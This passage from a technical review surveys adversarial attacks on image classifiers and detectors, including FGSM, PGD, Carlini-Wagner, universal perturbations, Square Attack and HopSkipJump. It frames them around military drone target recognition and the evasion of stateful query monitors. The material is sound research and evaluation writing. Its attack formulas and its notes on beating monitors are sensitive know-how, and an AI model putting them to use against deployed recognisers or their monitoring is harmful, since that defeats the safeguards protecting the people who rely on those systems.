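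A Russian company claims to have gone further with the Hornet, the American-designed drone that Ukraine flies against supply trucks. In *Russian engineers have hacked the brain of the Ukrainian Hornet drone*, Mironov (2026) reports an account that the company's chief designer, Dmitry Kuzyakin, gave to the state news agency TASS. Kuzyakin said that engineers made the drone's computer fly simulated missions, in which it found and destroyed targets, until they fully understood how it worked. He said they also gained access to its protocols and data libraries. If this is true, they could show the recogniser any scene and watch how it reacted. Suya and colleagues use a very similar case as their example of unlimited queries, in which the attacker has the model on their own hardware but encryption protects its parameters.

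The claim comes from the company alone and includes no technical detail. Lenta.ru's *Myth of "smart AI" in the Ukrainian Hornet drone dispelled* (2026) reports that Kuzyakin had said in October that the Hornet had no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition. Both statements can be true, since a network with fixed weights is also a preset algorithm, but they leave it unclear what the engineers found.

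Wreckage also reveals details about sensors. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) identified the make and model of the camera in a Russian Geran-4 drone, which could help an analyst find its resolution. The agency also found a Jetson Orin in a new cruise missile, but concluded only that the missile may use AI, because the Jetson is a general-purpose computer that can run many kinds of software. Such analysis appears to be routine. In *What a Russian drone sees*, Matiushenko describes a hidden Ukrainian workshop where specialists study the design, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones almost without a break.

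What investigators learn from a wrecked drone can go out of date. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a software patch takes days to weeks and that installing it takes hours. The weights recovered from a wreck may therefore differ from those in a drone flown a month or two later, although the camera and the architecture may stay the same for longer.

### Why evaluators assume the attacker knows everything

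Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. They base this on Kerckhoffs's principle, an 1883 rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows its whole design and lacks only the key. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the model draws afresh for each image can qualify, but a fixed set of numbers that it adds to every output does not, because an attacker can find them by subtracting the expected output from the real one.

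By this standard, the weights of a drone's recogniser make a poor key, because replacing them means training a new network and the enemy may recover a copy from any drone that lands without exploding.

Assuming a white-box attacker also saves work. An attacker who knows more can ignore the extra facts, so a model that resists every white-box attack within a given budget also resists every black-box attack within it, but the reverse is not true. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use this logic to spot bad tests. If a model seems to do better against a white-box attacker than against a black-box one, the white-box attack probably got stuck before finding the most damaging change. Testers can only try particular attacks, so a good white-box result does not prove that the model resists all of them.

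Assuming that an attacker has full knowledge is useful even if no such attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search with full knowledge might find it.

Some researchers assume the attacker knows less. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes supplementing white-box tests with a "translucent-box" attacker, who knows the whole training process but not the resulting weights. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends assuming that every attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. This is reasonable for a drone that the enemy can capture, but query access is a much stronger assumption for a recogniser that runs only in a guarded data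 centre.

### The charge that threat models are contrived

Gilmer and colleagues argued that most papers on defences against these attacks studied "toy games" with no link to a specific security problem. Zhang and colleagues cite them for the view that many threat models are "unrealistic or contrived". However, Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised assumptions about what the attacker can do, and objected much less to the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge.

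Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives an image at random and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make the changed image indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Spammers design their images from scratch, and people who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Knocking over a stop sign is easier than subtly altering it to fool a self-driving car, an attack imagined in some papers. It also works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

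The same argument applies to a truck near the front. The drone's operators have probably never seen the truck without its new paint, so they have no original to compare it with. The truck has to keep running and, if a person is watching, it should not attract attention. Within those limits, its crew can change anything about it. They can also use a net or smoke, which requires no knowledge of the network.

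Gilmer and colleagues also ask which side moves first. If the truck crews choose a pattern without studying the recogniser, the defender can photograph the painted trucks and train a new model on the pictures. But if the defender leaves a fielded model unchanged, the crews can use a captured copy to design their pattern. Knowledge of the model is most useful to the side that moves last, and in a long war the two sides take turns responding to each other.

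Goodfellow co-wrote both this critique and the guide by Carlini and colleagues, which partly answers it. Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on pixel changes do not match real threats well. They defend the limits as precise enough to measure, and argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This is convincing if the real attacker can do everything the laboratory attacker can, as someone with control of a drone's video stream could. A crew with paint can make much larger changes, but only to the truck, and cannot set the value of each pixel in the enemy's camera. A recogniser's weakness to faint digital changes therefore does not show that paint would fool it.

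## Attacks with full knowledge of the model

White-box attacks all depend on the gradient, which an attacker who has the model's weights and architecture can compute exactly. The simplest attack computes it once per image, and the most thorough computes it thousands of times.

### One step or many

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

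x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.002 moves as far as one with a gradient of 0.000002. To cause a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Either version takes one forward pass to get the scores and one backward pass to get the gradient, about as much computation as training on one image.

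A single step is the best possible attack on a linear model. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that was right at the start can be wrong for some pixels by the end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore recomputes the gradient after each small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test, in this form:

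x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection back into the budget. Suppose the budget is eight brightness levels and a pixel that began at 120 has reached 127. Another step of two would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the budget, and they can restart from other points and keep the most damaging result.

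Against an ordinary network, one step is often enough. FGSM cut the accuracy of a normally trained digit network from 99.2% to 6.4%, with a large budget of 0.3. Extra steps matter more against networks trained on attacked images. A CIFAR-10 network of this kind labelled 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps, so testing it only with FGSM would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. On a digit network trained in a similar way, 40 steps from one starting point left 93.2% accuracy. Taking 100 steps from each of 20 starting points left 89.3%, but required 2,000 gradients per image instead of 40.

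Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out rare, isolated changes to an image that would raise the loss much further.

PGD is still the usual first test. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack and says it is often used in training. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran PGD with 20 steps and three random starts, and counted the worst result for each image. FGSM is still a useful quick check, but Durgule notes that it underestimates how vulnerable a model is.

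### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change r that produces it. Their attack minimises

‖r‖ + c · f(x + r)

where ‖r‖ is the size of the change and f measures how far the network is from giving the wanted label t:

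f(x′) = max( max_(i≠t) Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Z_i is the raw score for label i. In the frigate example, the wanted label is "cruise ship" and κ is 0. If the raw scores are 4 for "frigate" and 2 for "cruise ship", f is 2. Once the scores are 3 and 3.5, the label has flipped and f is 0, so the attack only has to reduce the size of the change to the image. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the wrong label leads by κ.

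The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the image changes too little to flip the label, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 steps for each value, a total of 200,000 gradient computations. A short PGD attack uses 20. Most of the steps were a safety margin, since 1,000 per value usually came close to the best result. In one extreme case, they could make Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, give wrong labels by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which shifts brightness by at most one step out of 255.

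The Carlini-Wagner attack suits a tester who wants to know how much change a network can withstand, because the smallest successful change sets an upper limit on that amount. The boundary measurements by Paiton and colleagues had a similar aim. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) still included the Carlini-Wagner attack in their comparison in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. This method is less useful to an attacker in the field, who rarely needs the smallest possible change and may have little time to compute it.

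The Carlini-Wagner attack is also easy to run badly. Podder and Ghosh's *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) tested six white-box attacks from a standard software library on small networks. PGD reduced one network's accuracy to 1.4%, but Carlini-Wagner left it at 97.7%, even though it altered the images more than FGSM did. Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so it should not make such large changes and still leave accuracy that high. The 97.7% figure almost certainly comes from a faulty set-up, but without the other results it would look like evidence of a very robust network.

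### Models that hide their gradients

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test a defence called defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attack succeeded on every image, which showed that changes capable of misleading the distilled network did exist and that the earlier attacks had failed to find them.

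Researchers call this gradient masking. A model masks its gradient if following the gradient does not lead to changes that fool the model, even though such changes exist. This can happen by accident. Suppose an engineer multiplies all the raw scores in the frigate example by 100, so that 4, 2 and 1 become 400, 200 and 100. Every image keeps its label. But the softmax probability for "frigate" is now so close to 1 that a computer at ordinary precision rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual loss is computed as zero. FGSM and PGD then have no direction to follow, although the same changes to the image still fool the network.

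Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence. An improved form of PGD that used the ordinary loss lowered the defence's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, but a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing the raw scores by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

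*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes other ways in which defences cause the problem, and how an attacker gets round them:

- **Steps without a usable slope.** Rounding pixel values, for example, gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the rounding step as normal but leaves it out when computing the gradient.
- **Randomness.** If the model randomly resizes each image, a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
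- **Long loops.** Some defences clean an image by repeated processing, which can make the gradient vanish or grow without limit. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

The study examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which their designers claimed could resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new methods broke six of these completely and one partly, reducing the accuracy of four of the seven to 0%.

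A model's gradients may be obfuscated if a single-step attack causes more errors than an iterative one, if random changes cause errors that PGD misses, or if an attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some images. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the absence of these signs as proof that gradients are not obfuscated, although the list does not cover every case.

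### Why testers use a suite of attacks

PGD also depends on the tester's choices, especially the step size and the loss. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that begin with steps of twice the budget and halve them when progress stalls. One uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a ratio of raw scores, which in its basic form is

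−(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_first − z_third)

where z_y is the score of the true label, and z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest scores. For the frigate this is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.67, and multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes and observes the scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

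Croce and Hein applied the suite to 49 models without random components, taken from recent papers on defences. In 48 cases the accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported, and in 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. One network's accuracy was 89.5% under the first version of PGD and 0% under the second. FAB did not reduce the accuracy of another network, but Square Attack cut it from 79.3% to 20.4%, further than any of the three attacks that used the weights. By contrast, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%.

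AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *VanillaBench* (2026) lists 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ranking for perturbations of up to 8/255 and 30 ImageNet models for perturbations of up to 4/255. For most of these models, PGD alone overestimates robustness only slightly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares 100-step PGD with AutoAttack on RobustBench's ImageNet classifiers. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

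AutoAttack can still overestimate the accuracy of a model with an unusual defence. Yu and colleagues studied a model with a spare "dummy" label for every real one. A ship classifier of this kind might have a second label, "frigate 2", which the software also reports as "frigate". An ordinary attack tries to make any other label score higher than "frigate", and "frigate 2" is the easiest to reach, so the software still gives the right answer. AutoAttack put the accuracy of one such model at 58.61%, but an attack that lowered the scores of both labels at once reduced it to 29.52%. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, concludes that no single procedure yet deals with gradient masking in every kind of model.

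These failures affect any attempt to measure how much knowledge of the model helps an attacker. If the white-box attack in a comparison is weak, an attacker without the weights will seem almost as dangerous as one who has them.

### One pattern for many images

All the methods so far compute a new change for each image, which is awkward with live video. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, and a 20-step PGD attack would have to run the network forwards and backwards 20 times in that interval. A universal perturbation avoids this. It is a single pattern v, computed in advance, that the attacker adds to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions:

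‖v‖ ≤ ε and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the label the network gives image x, P is the probability over all natural images, and δ is the share of images that the pattern may fail to change. Their method goes through a set of sample images one by one. Whenever the current pattern does not change an image's label, the method finds the smallest addition that would, adds it to the pattern and trims the result back to the budget. It repeats this process over the whole set until the pattern changes the label of enough images.

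The patterns, computed from 10,000 sample photographs and limited to ten brightness steps, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six networks they were computed for. Even with 500 samples, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, they changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. These figures are not quite error rates, because they include changed labels on images that the network had already got wrong. The wrong answers clustered on a few labels that nobody had chosen.

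The attacker needs the model's weights and some representative images to compute the pattern. Applying it to an image then takes one addition per pixel and requires no gradient or copy of the network.

### The TNO vehicle experiment

Van Lier and colleagues attacked a vehicle detector with a universal perturbation. They trained YOLOv3 on video of the nine vehicles, starting from weights others had trained on everyday photographs. They then computed the perturbation with PGD-style steps towards an empty list of detections, with a budget of 8/255. For the main test, they computed it only from every fifth frame of daytime mid-wave infrared video taken at 1,500 metres, and added it to the video from seven other distances.

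| Distance | mAP without pattern | mAP with pattern | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

The mean fell from 0.55 to 0.07 across these seven distances, and the reported average reduction is 88.6%. The paper's abstract reports a median reduction above 95% for this test, but the median of the seven reductions in its results is about 90%. The largest percentage reductions were at the two longest distances, where the detector was already weakest.

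Random noise lowered the mean mAP by less than 1%. A shuffled version of the pattern, with the same pixel values in a different arrangement, lowered it by 16%, to 0.46. Most of the original pattern's damage therefore came from the arrangement of its pixels, which the attacker needs a model to compute.

In a second test, they computed a pattern from two vehicles, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the sport utility vehicle, and applied it to the other seven. The mean mAP fell from 0.62 to 0.02 in daytime infrared, from 0.63 to 0.08 in infrared at night and from 0.70 to 0.19 in visible light. The median reduction in daytime infrared was 97%, so the abstract's "above 95%" is correct here. The attack was less effective in visible light, where the detector's score for the BTR-70 armoured carrier fell only from 0.92 to 0.41.

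The patterns were much less effective on video from another sensor or time of day. The table gives the mean reduction in mAP for each combination.

| Pattern computed on | Applied to daytime infrared | Applied to night infrared | Applied to daytime visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime infrared | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Night infrared | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Daytime visible | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Van Lier and colleagues conclude that the attack no longer succeeds when the camera changes. But they trained a separate YOLOv3 detector for each of the three kinds of video, so a pattern moved to another kind was also tested on a network with different weights. The three detectors shared a design, training settings and starting weights. The experiment cannot show how much of the attack's drop in success came from the new images and how much from the new weights. Testing the daytime pattern on night video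 with the daytime detector would have helped to separate the two, but the study does not report this test. A reduction of around 40% between the two infrared settings is still a serious loss for the defender.

The other results apply to narrow conditions. The detector was trained on frames from the same videos used in the tests, and the recordings contain no rain or haze. Van Lier and colleagues also do not know how well such a pattern would work on newer detectors or ones that combine several frames. The pattern would not affect software that finds moving objects without a neural network.

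To carry out this attack, a real attacker would need control of the camera or its output stream in addition to the detector's weights, because the researchers added the pattern to the video digitally. Van Lier and colleagues suggest that someone could gain this control during maintenance, through a supplier or through a software update, but they consider a successful white-box attack on a well-protected military system unlikely.

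The attack's success could also depend on where the attacker enters the video stream. The videos are grey, but YOLOv3 requires three colour channels, so the software copies each grey frame three times. The TNO pattern has three channels, which can differ from one another. An attacker who tampered with the grey signal before the copying could insert only one channel, and the study did not test a pattern with that restriction.

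## Attacks that use only the model's answers

An attacker without the weights cannot compute a gradient, but may be able to query the model. The number of queries an attack needs depends mainly on what the model returns (scores for every label, one score or only a label) and on whether the attacker wants any wrong label or a specific one.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose the ship classifier returns exact probabilities. The attacker brightens one pixel of the frigate image by one step, and the probability of "frigate" drops from 0.844 to 0.842. Darkening the same pixel instead raises it to 0.845. The attacker now knows that this pixel should be brighter, without having seen a single weight. In general, the two-sided difference

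∂L/∂x_i ≈ ( L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h

estimates the gradient of the loss L at pixel i. Here h is a small step, and e_i is an image with a 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. This takes two queries per pixel, or 20,000 for one full gradient of a 10,000-pixel image. An attacker with the weights gets the same gradient from one forward and one backward pass.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO* that estimating one full gradient for Inception v3 would take 536,406 queries, two for each of the 268,203 numbers in a colour image. At 20 milliseconds per query, that is about three hours. Their attack therefore estimates the gradient for a small batch of pixel values, updates those values and moves on to another batch, giving priority to the pixels that matter most. It did about as well as the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack.

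A cheaper method tests many pixels at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a technique called natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker draws a pattern u of random numbers, one for each pixel, and submits the image twice, once with a faint copy of the pattern added and once with it subtracted. After k patterns, the estimate is

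g = (1 / 2kσ) Σ_j ( P(x + σu_j) − P(x − σu_j) ) u_j

where P is the probability of the label the attacker wants and σ is the strength of the pattern. Patterns that raise P a lot get a large weight in the sum, and patterns that lower it get a negative one. With 50 patterns, the estimate takes 100 queries, however many pixels the image has.

With 50 patterns, the estimate is very rough. In the linear example with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.02, the true signal at each pixel is 0.02, but the other 9,999 pixels add a random error of about 2/√k, where k is the number of patterns. For 50 patterns, that error is 0.28, and the attacker would get about 53% of the signs right, compared with 50% by guessing. Flipping the label takes 66%, which would require about 1,700 patterns, or 3,400 queries. That is still only a sixth of the queries needed for the full gradient, because the attacker doesn't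 need every sign.

The attacker makes a new estimate at each small step, so the random errors tend to cancel while movement in the true direction adds up. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 samples per estimate and fed the results into PGD in place of the real gradient. Half of their successful attacks on Inception v3 needed no more than 11,550 queries, enough for about 230 estimates, even though each attack had to produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance.

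### Searching at random

An attacker who sees the full scores can also attack without a gradient. In *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each brighter or darker by the full budget. The attacker then picks a square at a random position, shifts its colours up or down by the full budget and submits the result. The attacker keeps the change if it shrinks the true label's lead over the other labels, and otherwise discards it and tries another square. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

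Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on three ImageNet networks. The attack could change each pixel by up to about 13 brightness steps and make up to 10,000 queries per image. Any wrong label counted as a success.

| Network | Failures | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 means that the opening stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images, before the attacker had learned anything from it. Suya and colleagues similarly found that the first query succeeded on about 35% of images against Inception v3. Random noise hardly affects a network, but the stripes are random only from column to column, and convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, are particularly sensitive to such regular patterns. The squares work for a similar reason,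 since a solid block can cover a whole filter. Changing the same number of scattered pixels instead raised the mean for ResNet-50 from 73 queries to 339.

Suya and colleagues note that many attacks of this kind cause errors in fewer than 100 queries. These results are for the easiest aim, on networks with 1,000 labels, many of them for similar things. A classifier with ten well-separated vehicle types may be harder to fool, so the figures may not apply directly to it.

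Recent work has made the search more efficient. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, found that an attack that only lowers the true label's score can drift between several wrong labels without reaching any of them. Their version soon settles on whichever wrong label scores highest. Over 4,500 runs on five ImageNet classifiers, this raised the success rate by up to 27 percentage points, but it did not help attacks that already compared the true label with the highest-scoring wrong one, as Square Attack normally does. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, limited the area of the change instead of its strength. They covered a nominal 1–2% of the image with simple rectangles and still reported high success with few queries.

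### Working from labels alone

A label alone is informative only near the decision boundary, where a small change to the image can flip the label. Label-only attacks therefore start with an image that the model already gets wrong, even if it looks very different from the original, and bring it closer to the original.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first such method that worked on large image networks. To make a frigate pass as a cruise ship, the attacker would start with a photograph of a cruise ship. At each step, the attacker makes a small random change that keeps the image equally far from the frigate picture, then moves the image slightly towards that picture. If the label is still "cruise ship", the attacker keeps the new image, and otherwise returns to the previous one. The picture gradually turns into the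 frigate while the label stays the same. In one example, a photograph of a Dalmatian clearly looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

The Boundary Attack's final changes to the images were about as small as those from white-box attacks, but its search was slow. On ResNet-50, it ran the network 1.2 million times on average before it stopped improving, while the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. An attacker who only wants the change to be hard to see can stop much earlier.

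Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, got more out of each label. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Find the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between the misread image and the original. Ten queries locate it to about a thousandth of the starting distance.
2. Add many faint random patterns to the image at the boundary. Patterns that keep the wrong label count as +1 and the others as −1, and the weighted average of the patterns approximates the gradient.
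3. Move in that direction, away from the boundary, and start again.

The Boundary Attack discards every change that makes the model stop giving the wrong label, whereas HopSkipJump includes those failed changes in its average. The table gives the median size of the change HopSkipJump needed, measured as the largest shift in any pixel value on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Queries | CIFAR-10, any error | CIFAR-10, chosen error | ImageNet, any error | ImageNet, chosen error |
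|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 34 | 14.5 | 84 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 56 |
| 20,000 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 23 |

When changes to the image were limited to eight steps, 1,000 queries were enough to make the classifier give any wrong label to a typical CIFAR-10 image. When the attacker wanted a specific wrong label on ImageNet, the change needed was still almost three times the limit after 20,000 queries.

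A newer family of attacks, called ray search, makes every pixel either brighter or darker by the same amount. The attacker measures how far the image must move in a given combination of signs before the label changes, then flips the signs in one block of pixels and keeps the flip if the distance gets shorter. The search continues with smaller blocks until the distance fits the budget. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that such searches can, with enough queries, approach the result of FGSM, the one-step white-box attack. It also cites evidence that getting the signs right for the top 20–30% of the gradient is enough for over 70% success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The figure is similar in the linear example, where knowing 32% of the signs and guessing the rest makes 66% of them right.

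The hard part of causing a chosen error is finding any combination of signs that leads to the wanted label. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that on ImageNet, signs taken from a random picture of some other class led to the wanted label in 0.5% of cases, compared with 10.1% for signs taken from a picture of the wanted class. Their attack tries many varied pictures of the wanted class, at one query each, before refining anything. It had the highest success rate of six attacks at every limit from 500 to 5,000 queries. A collection of cruise ship photographs, which are easy to get, would save the frigate's crew queries.

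A poorly set up search can make a model look safe. HEART's *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks*, a beginner's guide for testers, runs HopSkipJump on ten overhead images from a set with labels such as fishing vessel and oil tanker. Its first run allows only one random attempt to find a starting image that the classifier mislabels. According to the log, this attempt failed for most of the ten images, so the attack never began on them and the software returned them unchanged. A tester who looked only at the accuracy afterwards might wrongly conclude that the classifier had resisted the attack.

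### What each missing score costs

Ilyas and colleagues compared attacks that used three kinds of answer from the same Inception v3 network. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label and could change each pixel by at most about 13 brightness steps.

| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
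| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last figure is due more to the attack's method than to the label-only setting. The attack had no scores to work from, so it made a substitute by adding faint noise to the image 50 times and counting how often the wanted label came up. Each substitute score took 50 queries, and 50 times 49,624 is about 2.5 million. Later label-only attacks dropped this step and needed far fewer queries.

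Suya and colleagues started from the setting in the table's middle row for the experiment in which they found that extra information did not help. They too tried to make ImageNet networks give a chosen wrong label, showed the attacker only the top label and its score, and allowed 100,000 queries per image. They compared three attacks: the top-score version of NES from the table; their own adaptation of Square Attack, which starts from a picture of the wanted class and uses random squares to bring it closer to the original image; and SignFlip, which uses only the label. The adapted Square Attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip mostly beat both.

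One reason may be that the top score helps the attacker little here. The attacker wants to raise the score of "cruise ship", but the model returns that score only when "cruise ship" is already the top label. All three attacks therefore have to keep the wanted label on top throughout, and the score only adds how secure its lead is. SignFlip doesn't use the score and looks for smaller changes directly. The top score is more useful to an attacker who wants any error, because it belongs to the true label until the attack succeeds. Most full-score attacks then work unchanged, as Suya and colleagues point out. The same should hold for making an object vanish from a detector that prints a confidence beside each box.

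Attackers succeed much more often when they can see the complete list of scores than when they see only the top label. Suya and colleagues report that, at 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time and full-score attacks nearly 100%. Hiding all but the top label therefore makes it much harder, though not impossible, for an attacker to cause a chosen error.

Researchers disagree about what real systems return. Suya and colleagues think a system is most likely to return a few top scores, while *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) states that cloud vision and biometric services often reveal only the label. Both claims are about commercial services.

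### Query limits and monitoring

These attacks have also worked on commercial services. Brendel and colleagues attacked two Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities, using 100-by-100-pixel pictures and only the top label. These models were harder to fool than ImageNet networks, but most of the altered pictures looked almost identical to the originals. Ilyas and colleagues made Google's Cloud Vision service label a picture of skiers "dog", although they had to double their usual budget. Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, saved queries by using prior knowledge of natural images, for instance favouring smooth changes over fine-grained noise. The attack made services from Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and Google miss pedestrians.

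The simplest protection is to limit the number of queries or charge for them. In 2019, Chen and colleagues reported that Google's service allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, the three medians in the table above would take about 6 minutes, 28 minutes and 25 hours. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its models in 2018, so even the largest median, 2.7 million queries, would have cost roughly $6,500. Such limits might deter a casual attacker, but not a state. A cap of a few hundred queries per customer would seriously hinder attacks that aim for a chosen error, but not the many untargeted attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

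A monitor can also look for the repeated, similar queries that an attack requires. Estimating one gradient with 50 patterns means sending 100 nearly identical pictures of the same frigate, which ordinary customers have little reason to do. Stateful defences record past queries and raise an alarm when too many new ones resemble them. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which proposes a different protection against score-based attacks, cites several such monitors, including one from 2025 that analyses how each query updates earlier ones.

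Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a well-known stateful monitor, detected none of their label-only attacks. Their method chooses its first direction from the frequencies in the original image, which takes no queries, and is designed to need few queries from there. This result does not show that other stateful monitors would fail, but military video poses a further problem for all of them. A camera following a truck at 30 frames per second produces long runs of nearly identical images, as an attack does, so a monitor strict enough to catch the attack might raise constant false alarms.

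### Where queries could come from in war

An attacker would most plausibly get the model's answers from a captured device, such as the Hornet that a Russian company claims to have studied. A device that processes 30 frames per second can process 1,800 queries a minute, the same as Google's old limit, and nobody is monitoring it. An attacker who can extract the weights doesn't need queries, so this method matters mainly when encryption protects the weights.

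The number of queries then matters less than the attacker's computing time. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks on Inception v3. The attack that chose each query by elaborate statistical modelling did better when queries were scarce, but a simple ray search succeeded far more often in the same running time. It also matters which outputs the attacker can read from the device. A debugging port might give every score, whereas the steering commands may show only whether the software has accepted a target.

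If a supplier sold the same recogniser to civilian customers, an opponent could open an account through a front company and query it. Researchers have successfully attacked commercial services, but these were general image labellers and face or brand recognisers, so the results do not show that an attacker could reach a military recogniser this way. A shared base model is easier to obtain. If the developers started from a public network, the attacker can download it and query it without limit, but its answers are not those of the finished recogniser. Attackers can also combine the two kinds of access. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients from substitute models to guide a label-only search.

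Even with good access, most query attacks produce a change for only one image, so each video frame may need a new search. Suya and colleagues list one label-only attack that builds a universal pattern instead. In either case, the attacker has to get the change into the camera's data stream.

An opponent can observe at most how a recogniser behaves in use. A truck crew can change the paint and see whether drones still attack, which amounts to one label-only answer per sortie. HopSkipJump needed about 1,000 answers for a small change to a small photograph. It also relied on setting every pixel exactly and getting the same answer to the same image each time, neither of which the crew can do. Nor can the crew tell whether a drone passed by because the recogniser failed or because its operator preferred another target, its battery was low or jamming cut its video link.

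## Attacks built on a substitute model, and what each missing fact costs

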